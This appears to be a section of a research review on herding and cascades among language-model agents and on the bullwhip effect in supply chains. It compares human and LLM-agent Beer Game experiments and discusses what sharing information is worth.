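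De Marzo and colleagues also found that larger models tended to follow majorities more closely, although the effect was pronounced in only one of the three model families they compared. This seems to conflict with the music experiment, where more capable models herded less. The tasks may explain the difference. The opinion agents saw only other agents' opinions and had to answer with little or no reasoning, whereas the music agents could read the lyrics, and the most capable ones could reason about them. A more capable model may make better use of whatever information it has, but neither experiment tested this.

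Group size can also change which option wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game in which random pairs of agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its own and its partners' choices from its last five encounters. It makes sense for agents to follow others in this game because the goal is to match.

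In most of their simulations, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew agents' choices from those probabilities. When GPT-4o agents had to settle on "White" or "African", groups of three chose "African" 60% of the time. The figure rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and almost 100% for groups of 1,000.

Groups did not always settle on the word that their agents initially preferred. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", agents based on four different models had nearly identical initial preferences, yet groups based on two of the models converged on "her" and groups based on the other two on "his". Testing a single agent would have revealed these outcomes only if the test covered the agent's responses to different histories.

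Large groups were predictable in the naming game, but music worlds with 720 agents often disagreed with one another. This is probably because every music agent saw the same running totals, so an early accident could influence every later agent. In the naming game, accidents happened separately in many pairs and largely cancelled out in big groups, so the model's systematic tendencies determined the outcome.

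### Predicting a cascade from one agent's responses

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether measurements of a single agent are enough to predict how a whole network will behave. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of those accounts shared the post. The researchers call the resulting spread of shares an information cascade, although the agents had no private signals about a correct answer.

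The researchers made their prediction in three steps. First, they measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, with up to 155 contacts. Because the agents saw only the post and these two numbers, *f* is their complete response rule for that post.

Next, they allowed for repeated chances to share. An agent that has seen its number of sharing contacts rise from one to *m* will have shared the post with probability

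*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

If the agent has a 10% chance of sharing when one contact has shared, 30% when two have and 50% when three have, the probability that it has shared by the end is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 68.5%.

The last step works out how far the post spreads. Let *s* be the fraction of agents that share it at the outset, and *a* the probability that a randomly chosen contact ends up sharing it. These must satisfy

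*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *A*(*a*),

where *A*(*a*) is the average chance that a contact who did not start out sharing the post does so later, if each of its own other contacts shares with probability *a*. The average uses *F* and gives more weight to well-connected agents, because more links lead to them. Starting with *a* at zero, one calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new *a*, and repeats until it stops changing. The final value gives the predicted size of the cascade.

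The predictions closely matched simulations in which the model made every decision. The match included the fraction of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this is expected when agents have no memory and researchers have measured how the agents respond to everything they see. The results were more informative when the researchers left something out.

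The number of contacts who share a post can affect whether a language-model agent shares it, even when the fraction of sharing contacts is the same. Many models of social contagion assume that only the fraction matters. An agent with two sharing contacts out of ten shared a post at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, predictions that averaged over this difference misjudged the final size of the cascade by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

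The method therefore needs detailed measurements, about two million queries per post in this case. Baumann and Starnini tested one model, one prompt and four posts, and agents with memories or distinct personas would need further measurements. Their result shows how useful a response rule can be to an outside observer, but not whether the agents would have decided better if they had known each other's rules.

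### Private signals and a correct answer

To tell whether agents defer too much, researchers need a task in which the justified amount of deference is known. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports a version of the urn experiments with nine models. Each model played a clinician, a lawyer or an investment analyst who had to choose between two equally likely possibilities. It received one private clue, the choices of one to three advisers, and the accuracy of each source.

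The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a higher weight means the models relied too much on that source. The last column covers cases where the clue and the advisers' choices cancelled out, so a perfect reasoner would have no reason to prefer either option.

| Scenario | Accuracy of each source | Weight on private clue | Weight on advisers' choices | Followed own clue when evidence was balanced |
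|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | about 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

In the scenario with the least accurate sources, the models gave advisers' choices nearly twice as much weight as their own clue. In the other two scenarios, they gave every source too little weight. When the evidence favoured one option, they chose it at average rates between 85% and 100%.

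If agents in a line behaved as they did in the legal scenario, wrong cascades could last in a setting where human cascades usually break. But each level of accuracy appeared in only one scenario, so the legal wording may have caused some of the difference.

The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of a real cascade, which is working out whether some advisers have copied others. The models did not have to do this because the stated accuracy applied to each adviser separately. They also did not receive one another's answers as evidence. The results therefore measure deference in single decisions, and cannot show how often a sequence of model agents would settle on the wrong answer.

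### Judging before seeing the count

The simplest remedy for herding is to have agents judge independently before they see what others chose. The music experiment tested a strict version of this in its independent worlds, where agents never saw the counts, and it removed almost all the unpredictability. A system that collects verdicts separately and reveals only the final tally should therefore produce much the same ranking each time.

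Independent votes can produce a repeatable result that is still wrong. If all the agents are copies of one model, their votes mostly reflect that model's preferences, and adding more copies will not remove a shared bias. Agents that never see others' choices also cannot benefit from other agents' better information.

In a milder version, agents can revise their first answers. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested this with groups of five copies of GPT-4o mini on hard multiple-choice questions that the model was unsure about. Each agent answered alone, saw the other four answers and then answered again. On average, agents changed their answers 55% of the time.

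| Condition | Groups that agreed unanimously | Groups that agreed on the right answer | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, alone | 13% | 4% | about 31% |
| Revised answers, after seeing the others | 56% | 18% | about 32% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, alone | 28% | 23% | about 82% |

The last column is calculated by dividing the two before it. Seeing one another's answers made the agents agree four times as often, but their agreement was no more reliable than before. Agents who reasoned step by step without seeing one another's answers agreed less often, and were usually right when they did. The groups may have agreed on different questions in each condition, so the percentages in the last column are not perfectly comparable. Still, the revised answers would have badly misled a user who took unanimity as a sign of accuracy.

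Instructions to resist had little effect. Agents that Cho and colleagues told to "be stubborn" still changed their answers on these questions 55% of the time. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) had agents commit to private answers before a discussion, but the groups still followed majorities more often than human groups did. A private first answer therefore gives little protection if agents can abandon it. To keep the benefit of private answers, a system has to use them in its final decision, for example by counting them as votes.

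Hiding others' choices helps when agents would misread them. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people moved four at a time. On average, participants would have done much better if they had ignored earlier choices and relied on their own information. But hiding choices can reduce accuracy when the others are right. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Hussain and Nielbo compared ways to reduce conformity across 23 models and found that most methods made agents better at resisting wrong peers but worse at learning from correct ones. Letting models reason improved both abilities on questions whose answers they could work out, but the trade-off remained on two other sets of questions.

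## The bullwhip effect: why orders swing more at each step up a supply chain

Agents in a cascade copy each other's choices, but in a supply chain one firm's order becomes the next firm's demand, so mistakes and precautions can grow as they pass from firm to firm. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how executives at Procter & Gamble (P&G) noticed this with Pampers diapers. Shops sold the diapers at a fairly steady rate, but distributors' orders to P&G varied surprisingly widely, and P&G's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. The executives called this the bullwhip effect.

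### The Beer Game

The standard laboratory version is the Beer Game, which MIT developed in the 1960s to teach management students. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language-model agents. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives goods, ships what its customer has ordered, and decides how much to order from the next stage up or, at the factory, how much to brew. A player that runs out of beer keeps the unfilled orders as a backlog and fills them later.

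Players may not talk to one another. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see just the orders that reach them and their own stock, backlog and past orders. Goods take at least four weeks to arrive after an order, or three at the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case costs 50 cents a week in stock and $1 a week in backlog. The team tries to minimise its total cost, so the players have no conflict of interest.

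*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) uses a version of the game in which each player starts with 12 cases. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, when they start buying 8 a week for the rest of the game. Suppose the retailer reacts at once and orders 8. It still receives only 4 cases a week for the next four weeks, so its stock falls by 16 and it ends up 4 cases short. To get back to 12, it has to order 16 cases more than it sells at some point. The wholesaler then sees orders above 8 and, like the supplier with the order for 120 units, cannot tell how much of the increase is restocking. Its own stock is falling too, so it also orders extra to restock, and the distributor and the factory do the same.

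Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 students and business executives. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, around week 20, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. The players' backlogs reached 35 cases on average. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and their stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases.

The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. The rule had an advantage because Sterman chose its settings by testing them on the game itself. Even so, the gap suggests that missing information accounts for only part of the teams' excess costs.

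### How careful forecasting amplifies orders

Some amplification occurs even if nobody makes a mistake. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), calculated how much a common ordering rule produces. Suppose a retailer's goods arrive *L* weeks after it orders them (the lead time). Each week it forecasts its sales as the average of the last *m* weeks. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on order, up to a target of *L* weeks of forecast sales. Each order therefore equals the past week's sales plus any change in the target.

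When a new week's sales, *D*(*t*), enter the average, the sales from *m* weeks earlier drop out. The forecast changes by (*D*(*t*) − *D*(*t* − *m*))/*m*, and the target changes by *L* times as much. The order is therefore

*q*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) + (*L*/*m*) × (*D*(*t*) − *D*(*t* − *m*)) = (1 + *L*/*m*) × *D*(*t*) − (*L*/*m*) × *D*(*t* − *m*).

If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the variances of the two terms add up:

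Var(*q*)/Var(*D*) = (1 + *L*/*m*)² + (*L*/*m*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*m* + 2*L*²/*m*².

With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, this comes to 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the retailer's orders vary more than twice as much as its sales. This figure is a minimum that still holds if the retailer also adjusts its safety stock, the extra it keeps in case sales exceed the forecast.

For example, a retailer that normally sells 100 units sells 120 in one week. Its forecast rises by 4 and its target by 8, so it orders 128. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 92. If the wholesaler, distributor and factory each apply the same rule to the order for 128 as it moves up the chain, the wholesaler orders 139, the distributor orders 155 and the factory makes 177.

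If the retailer never updated its forecast, it would order exactly what it sold and so avoid amplifying the swings, but it would also miss any lasting change in demand. Averaging over a longer period is a compromise. A 50-week average lowers the variance ratio from 2.12 to 1.08, but the retailer then takes most of a year to recognise a permanent rise.

*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues on the same work, extends the result to longer chains. When each firm sees only the orders from the stage below, the stages' ratios multiply, which gives a lower bound of 2.12⁴, or 20.2, at the fourth stage. When all the firms see customer demand and forecast from it, the single-stage formula applies with *L* replaced by the sum of the lead times up to that stage. For four stages, the sum is 8 weeks and the ratio is 1 + 16/5 + 128/25 = 9.32.

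| Stage | Orders only, lower bound | Orders only, exact | Customer demand shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 13.5 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.32 |

The third column comes from applying the order equation four times in a row. The exact values exceed the bound because orders, unlike sales, are not independent from week to week. The retailer's high order of 128 leads to a low one of 92 five weeks later, just as the high order drops out of the wholesaler's average, so both changes lower the wholesaler's own order.

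Sharing demand slows the growth because nobody mistakes another firm's restocking for extra sales, but some growth remains because each firm still has to change its own target when the forecast changes. In the example of one week with sales of 120, the factory would make 152 units instead of 177. The model lets firms return unwanted goods for free to keep the algebra manageable, but Chen and colleagues' simulations indicate that this assumption makes little difference.

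### Four reasons to order unevenly

Forecasting is one of four causes that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang identify. They argue that all four arise from rational decisions, so companies should change how the supply chain works instead of how their managers think. With forecasting, a firm that sees higher sales has reason to expect them to continue, and if its lead time is long, it has to order enough to cover several weeks of them at once.

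The second cause is ordering in batches. P&G estimated that each invoice to a customer cost $35 to $75 to process, and a full truck carries goods more cheaply than a partly filled one. A shop that sells 10 units every week may therefore order 40 every fourth week, so its supplier receives weekly orders of 40, 0, 0 and 0. The peaks would largely cancel out if shops ordered in different weeks, but many companies run their planning software at the start or end of the month, so their orders arrive together.

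Price changes have a similar effect. If a manufacturer's temporary discount exceeds the cost of storage, a distributor gains by stocking up. It then buys nothing until it has sold the extra stock. By one estimate, 80% of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the US grocery industry involved buying ahead of need, usually because of an attractive price.

The last cause is rationing. If a supplier runs short and divides its goods in proportion to orders, customers gain by ordering more than they need and cancelling the excess later.

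Better information would help with some of these causes more than others. A supplier that sees a shop's daily sales will not be surprised by a batch of 40, but the shop still has a reason to order in batches, because a truck costs the same whether it is full or not. Sharing sales figures also doesn't make a discount less attractive. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang therefore also recommend measures such as cheaper ordering, trucks with mixed loads, steady prices, and rationing by past sales instead of current orders.

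### Forgetting what is already on the way

Sterman's players had no reason to order in batches, buy ahead of price rises or compete for scarce beer. They did have to forecast unknown demand, but their orders swung far more than careful forecasting would require. To find out why, Sterman fitted this rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected incoming orders + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × goods on order).

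Here *α* is the fraction of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the fraction of goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value of *β* is 1, because goods on order will eventually arrive. The average was 0.34, and only 5 of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had ordered. Sterman compares the mistake to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one has not arrived.

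Two of the factories show how much this matters. In one team, the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20. The factory's player ordered about two-thirds of the shortage each week and ignored everything already in production. The factory's orders reached 50 cases, and its stock later rose to 69. In another team, the distributor's orders rose to 50, but the factory's player counted all the beer in production and ordered only about a third of the remaining shortage each week. The factory's orders rose less than the distributor's.

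Updating a forecast is locally rational, but ignoring goods on order is not, since the players had a written record of their own orders. More information from the supplier might not have fixed the problem.

But sharing only decisions makes the mistake harder to discover. After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases, followed by a fall, and many blamed their losses on erratic customers. They were shocked to learn that demand had changed only once, from 4 cases to 8. Players who saw only incoming orders had no good way to tell their customers' behaviour from their teammates', or to see how their own orders had contributed. People may still be able to learn from experience, as Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly with repeated practice.

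### When everyone knows the demand

If players knew the pattern of customer demand, and it had no trend, they would not need to update a forecast. In theory, they should each order what their own customer orders, and the bullwhip effect should disappear. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, tested this with 44 business students in 11 teams. They told everyone that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and left this on the board during the game.

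The variance of orders still rose in 27 of the 33 steps from one stage to the next, and factories' average order variance was about 5.4 times that of retailers. All 44 players gave goods on order less weight than goods in stock. On average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's order by 0.24 cases and an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03, when each should have reduced it by one case. A less formal test with 20 logistics professionals gave similar results, although many of them already knew the game.

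Croson and Donohue then ran the game with another 44 students who could see the stock and backlog of every player on their team. Order variance now rose in 23 of the 33 steps. The distributors and factories benefited most, perhaps because they could see shortages developing below them before the orders arrived. The extra information apparently helped players anticipate their customers' orders, but 42 of the 44 still gave too little weight to goods on order.

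The benefit of showing stock levels is uncertain. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repetition of the experiment at two universities. When stock levels were shown, the median player's order variance fell from 20.5 to 17.6 among 260 students in Texas, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.22), and from 30.9 to 19.8 among 224 students in Wisconsin (*p* = 0.048). Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication.

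Croson, Donohue and colleagues, in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), removed even more of the possible causes. Customers bought 4 cases every week, and every player knew it. Players began with no stock but had enough beer on order to deliver 4 cases a week. If everyone had ordered 4 cases every week, the team would have paid nothing. None of the ten teams did this, and one factory ordered 500 cases in a single week.

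The researchers suspected that players did not trust their teammates to order sensibly. They call this coordination risk, which arises when people do not know one another's response rules. One retailer reported keeping some stock "just in case something happened along the line". But a player can build stock only by ordering more than 4 cases, which pushes the supplier into a backlog and gives it a reason to order more too.

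They tested three changes, each with 40 new participants. In the first, they publicly explained the best rule, which was to order enough to bring stock plus goods on order up to 16 cases, or 12 at the factory. In the second, they explained the rule and had computers that followed it play the other three roles. In the third, they didn't explain the rule but started each player with 12 cases in stock.

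| Condition | Median standard deviation of a player's orders | Fraction of goods on order that the median player counted |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, known demand | 15.7 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| Best rule announced, computers in the other roles | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 12 cases of initial stock | 3.8 | 0.24 |

Announcing the rule cut the spread of orders by about two-thirds. The third row is not fully comparable with the others, because the human players in that condition never faced erratic incoming orders. Comparing only the retailers is fairer, because they received steady orders in every condition. Their figures were 3.9 when nobody explained the rule and 2.5 when the researchers announced it.

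These results only partly support the idea that mistrust was to blame. Players learned from the announcement both what they should do and what their teammates should do, so either could explain the improvement. Replacing the teammates with computers should have removed any remaining doubt about them, but the drop from 2.5 to 1.7 was not statistically significant.

Players' first moves also fit the theory poorly. In the original condition, 72% of players ordered something other than 4 cases before anything had gone wrong with their orders, deliveries or stock. The figure was 75% after the announcement and 69% with computer teammates, who gave players nothing to guard against. Players seemed to react less strongly to shortages in the improved conditions, but the differences were at most marginally significant.

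Extra stock cut the median team's cost from $9,151 to $1,890, even though players had to pay to hold it. It gave players time to absorb one another's mistakes, though it didn't make anyone's behaviour easier to predict. Extra stock could cost more than it saves for goods that are expensive to store or quick to spoil.

### What shared demand information is worth

In *The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain*, Lee, So and Tang (2000) modelled a manufacturer supplying a retailer whose customers' demand is correlated over time, so that high sales this week make high sales next week more likely. They concluded that the value of sharing sales data can be quite high, especially when the correlation is strong.

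Raghunathan (2001), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain*, used the same model and found that the manufacturer gained almost nothing. The results differ because Lee, So and Tang had the manufacturer forecast the next order with a simple formula, while Raghunathan let it use the whole order history and the statistical pattern of demand, which both papers assume it knows.

A simplified example shows how past orders can reveal sales. Suppose a retailer orders what it sold this week plus the increase since last week. If it sold 100 units last week and 110 this week, it orders 120. A manufacturer that knows the rule and last week's sales can work out that this week's sales were 110. If it has to guess last week's sales and is off by 16 units, its estimate for this week will be off by 8, next week's by 4, and so on. After a couple of months, it will know the retailer's sales almost exactly.

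The same reasoning applies to the rule in Chen and colleagues' model. A wholesaler that knew the retailer's rule could work out customer demand from the orders, so the large gap between the columns for shared and unshared demand partly reflects the assumption that firms don't make this inference. But the inference fails if the manufacturer doesn't know the rule, or if the retailer responds to something besides past sales, such as a new customer's contract.

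*Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information* (Cachon and Fisher, 2000) also found that sharing information helped only a little, but for a different reason. The model has one supplier serving several identical retailers, with random demand whose pattern never changes. Using shared information lowered total costs by an average of 2.2%. When the pattern is stable, recent sales are little help in predicting future sales, so the supplier learns less from them than it would in a market where demand shifts.

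Cachon and Fisher report that other improvements saved much more in their model. Cutting lead times nearly in half reduced costs by 21% on average, and halving batch sizes reduced them by 22%. The variance formula also shows a large benefit from shorter lead times. If the four firms in the earlier example halved their lead times to one week and shared nothing, the factory's variance ratio would fall from 37.7 to 6.3, compared with 9.3 if they shared demand but kept the original lead times.

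These papers do not support a single figure for the value of sharing. The value is most likely to be high when demand changes, lead times are long, and the supplier cannot infer the cause of an order from what it already knows.

### Evidence from real firms

Hewlett-Packard, like P&G, found the pattern in its own records. A major reseller's orders for one of its printers swung much more than the reseller's sales, and the printer division's orders for integrated circuits swung even more. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang also describe a soup manufacturer whose shipments to distributors varied far more than shops' sales, largely because distributors stocked up during promotions. Because they chose these cases to illustrate the effect, the cases show that it can be large but not how common it is.

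Sterman found a similar pattern in the wider economy. In US data from 1947 to 1987, production fluctuated more for basic materials than for consumer goods further down the chain. The bullwhip effect would produce this pattern, but materials producers may also face shocks unrelated to their customers' orders.

The strength of the effect varies. Croson and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cachon and others that found it most prevalent in wholesale industries and in industries with little seasonal variation. They also cite 2011 work by Chen and Lee showing that the measured effect can depend on whether researchers use weekly, monthly or longer totals. For example, the shop that orders 40 units every fourth week looks erratic in weekly figures but steady in four-weekly ones.

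In some partnerships, the supplier sees the customer's sales and stock and decides when to send more. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang report that inventory reductions of up to 25% were common under this arrangement. But the customer also stops placing orders, so the result does not show what sharing the data alone would have achieved.

Restocking shops in a way that keeps orders steadier does not necessarily lower the total cost. Chen and Samroengraja found this in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* by comparing two common restocking methods. In their model, a factory with limited capacity supplies several shops, and large shipments cost less per unit to transport.

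## Supply chains run by language-model agents

Human players of the Beer Game lose much of their money by overlooking beer they have already ordered. To test whether language-model agents make the same mistake, Long and colleagues gave each of the game's four roles to a separate agent. Like a human player, each agent sees only information about its own stage of the supply chain.

### Low average costs, erratic results

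Long and colleagues ran each setting 30 times and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech, who averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. The table gives the agents' average costs, also over 20 weeks. In some settings, every agent learned what customers were buying that week, or had a spending cap. In the last column, the prompt asked agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs.

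| Model | No help | Live customer demand | Spending cap | Both | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | not reported | $3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 | $2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 | $1,758 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 | $1,236 |

With live demand and a cap, the Qwen agents cost 80% less than the average student team. The model is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and Qwen2.5 3B in its table, but both are small. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The median team spent $1,735, less than the GPT-5 mini agents spent without help. But the Qwen agents spent only $652, which was also less than the best student team's $696.

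Total cost varied widely between runs of the same model, even though the instructions and customers were the same every time. In 25-week games without help, the standard deviation of the total cost was 26% of the mean for Qwen, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Student teams varied even more, from about $1,600 to $14,800, but each team had different people.

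### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues argue that the chain itself magnifies these differences. They repeat the game with identical customer demand and calculate how much each stage's order in a given week varies from run to run. They use the term "agent bullwhip" for growth in this variance from one stage to the next or from one week to the next. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation between weeks within a single game. If a factory ordered 4, 30, 4 and 30 cases in every run, its orders would vary widely from week to week, but there would be no agent bullwhip because the orders would not vary between runs.

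When demand also differs between games, the total variance of an order *q* has two parts:

Var(*q*) = variance, across demand patterns, of the average order + average variance of the order within a demand pattern.

For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be high or low. In week 15, the factory orders 30 cases on average if demand is high and 10 if it is low, with a standard deviation of 12 between runs in either case. Demand then contributes 10², or 100, to the variance in orders, and the agents' inconsistency contributes 12², or 144. More than half the variance would remain even if demand had no effect.

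To isolate the second part, Long and colleagues had customers buy 4 cases every week in every run. The Qwen agents' orders differed between runs anyway. The differences were slight at the retailer but much larger further up the chain and later in the game. Changes in demand cannot have caused these differences. But the standard prompt does not show the upstream agents that customer demand is steady, so better information might still have made their orders vary less.

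A simplified model shows how small inconsistencies can grow. Each stage keeps enough stock, including goods on order, to cover *θ* weeks of forecast orders. Its forecast gives a weight of *λ* to the latest order and the rest to the previous forecast. Every week, the agent also makes a random error in its stock target, with variance *σ*². If all stages are alike, the variance of orders at stage *k* under fixed demand is at least

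2*σ*² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k* − 1)), where Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*).

The factor of 2 arises because an agent that sets its target one case too high orders one case too many this week and one too few the next. The powers of Γ arise because each stage amplifies the errors it receives from the stages below. With *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 0.2, Γ is 2.6, and the minimum variances at the four stages are 2, 7.2, 20.7 and 55.9 times *σ*². The retailer's errors account for about 35 of the factory's 55.9, although they are barely visible in the retailer's own orders.

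In the model, errors at different stages and in different weeks are independent. Copies of one language model may instead tend to err in the same direction, so the actual growth could be larger or smaller.

### Why taking a vote does not help

People often make a language model more consistent by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 and then 100 answers. Orders still varied substantially between runs, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

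They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting goods on order. This seems to explain only part of the failure, because a purely systematic error would make every run bad in the same way. Some randomness must remain after the vote, for example when two order sizes are almost equally popular. Agents that overreact can then turn a small difference in orders into a large one. In the simplified model, halving *σ*² at every stage halves the factory's variance but leaves it 28 times as large as the retailer's.

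### Repairs that need no shared reasoning

A spending cap prevents the most extreme orders but does not improve the agents' decisions. In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand. Qwen's average cost fell by 22%, its worst cost by 45%, and the standard deviation of its cost fell from 26% to 12% of the mean. The researchers could set the cap easily because they knew how much customers would buy. A company would have to estimate this, and a cap that is too tight would stop its agents from meeting a real rise in demand.

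Training changes the agents' ordering habits. Long and colleagues trained Qwen on many simulated games, making decisions more likely if they had led to lower costs than in the other games. Demand in training was random, and its average changed from game to game. On the standard test, where demand rises once from 4 to 8 cases, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and the worst from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell to 13% of the mean.

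The trained agents still saw only their own stage's information, so at least 40% of the untrained agents' cost was avoidable without telling them anything more about each other. By comparison, showing Qwen live customer demand reduced its cost by only 7% in the 20-week game. Chopra and colleagues tested exchanging sensitivities in the same game, and any benefit from that has to be compared with the savings from training and from live customer demand.

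The researchers then trained a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's costs. The resulting chain cost more than one run by untrained agents. The successful training had also scored each decision by the costs of the agent's own stage, from that week to the end of the game, and this worked better than scoring by the whole chain's costs. But it used experience from all four stages to train one shared model, which then played every role. The failure of the separate models is therefore not simply a case of locally rational choices adding up to a bad result.

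The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding agents for their own costs, because each separate model also learned from only one stage's decisions and had to adapt to three partners that were changing at the same time. Either could explain some of the failure. The comparison does suggest that companies can't count on the chain improving if they train their own ordering agents separately.

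Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They replaced one agent in a team with a stronger model, using DeepSeek-R1 among DeepSeek-V3 agents and GPT-5 among GPT-4.1 agents. When the stronger model ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that stage's own cost fell but the whole chain's cost rose. Replacing the retailer did not have this drawback, and replacing all four agents lowered the total cost. The pattern disappeared when the agents could see one another's stock and backlogs.

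### A conflict over shared information

Long and colleagues found that giving the models live customer demand data lowered the average cost for every model tested, but they report no significance tests. If costs varied between runs as much as in the 25-week game, Qwen's 7% reduction could easily be chance. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini much more, cutting its cost by 69%. The stronger models did worse with this extra material than with live demand alone. Long and colleagues also report that data on stock and goods on order helped little and often made the swings worse, but they give no figures.

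Jiang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about sharing information. Letting agents see the stock and backlog at every stage lowered both order variance and cost for all four models. The agents played 20-week games, 32 times in each setting, with and without this information.

| Model | Median order variance, own data only | Median order variance, shared data | Chain's cost, own data only | Chain's cost, shared data |
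|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 567 | 412 |

In both conditions, the agents still gave goods on order too little weight, as people do.

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. When Jiang and colleagues shared the data, they also told agents to "make globally optimal decisions", while agents without the data were told to rely only on their own stage's information. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the change of goal. In Long and colleagues' tests of the same game, rewording the goal raised Qwen's cost by 70% and GPT-5 mini's by 22%, although they call the effect negligible for stronger models.

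The two teams also used different demand patterns. Jiang and colleagues used the same random but stable demand as Croson and Donohue. With that pattern, the latest sales are little help in predicting future ones, so knowing about shortages elsewhere in the chain may be more useful. In the standard game, upstream agents mainly need to know that demand has doubled permanently, and they can see that directly from live demand.

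Another possibility is that the agents in the two studies saw different kinds of stock data. Jiang and colleagues showed their agents stock on hand and backlogs. Long and colleagues report that data on goods on order and "inventory position" (usually stock on hand plus goods on order) helped little. A wholesaler with empty shelves and 30 cases on the way has the same inventory position as one with 30 cases in stock and none on the way. The combined number could therefore hide a shortage that the wholesaler's supplier needs to see.

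Results from two other groups loosely fit this explanation. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) shared inventory positions among agents based on 11 older models that do not reason at length before answering. Order variance fell significantly for only two of the models according to the paper's main table, or three according to its appendix. In some chains, upstream agents caused instability even when downstream agents responded sensibly to the data.

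In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave each agent data on its supplier's stock, backlog and lead time. They mostly found large benefits, but the same data can help or harm depending on the agent's goal. When agents balanced the costs of stock and backlog, factory orders varied 109 times as much as customer demand without the data and 6 times as much with it. When the researchers told agents to keep stock low and accept shortages, the data raised this ratio from 1.5 to 2.4 for the retailer and from 6.1 to 9.3 for the wholesaler, but lowered it for the factory.

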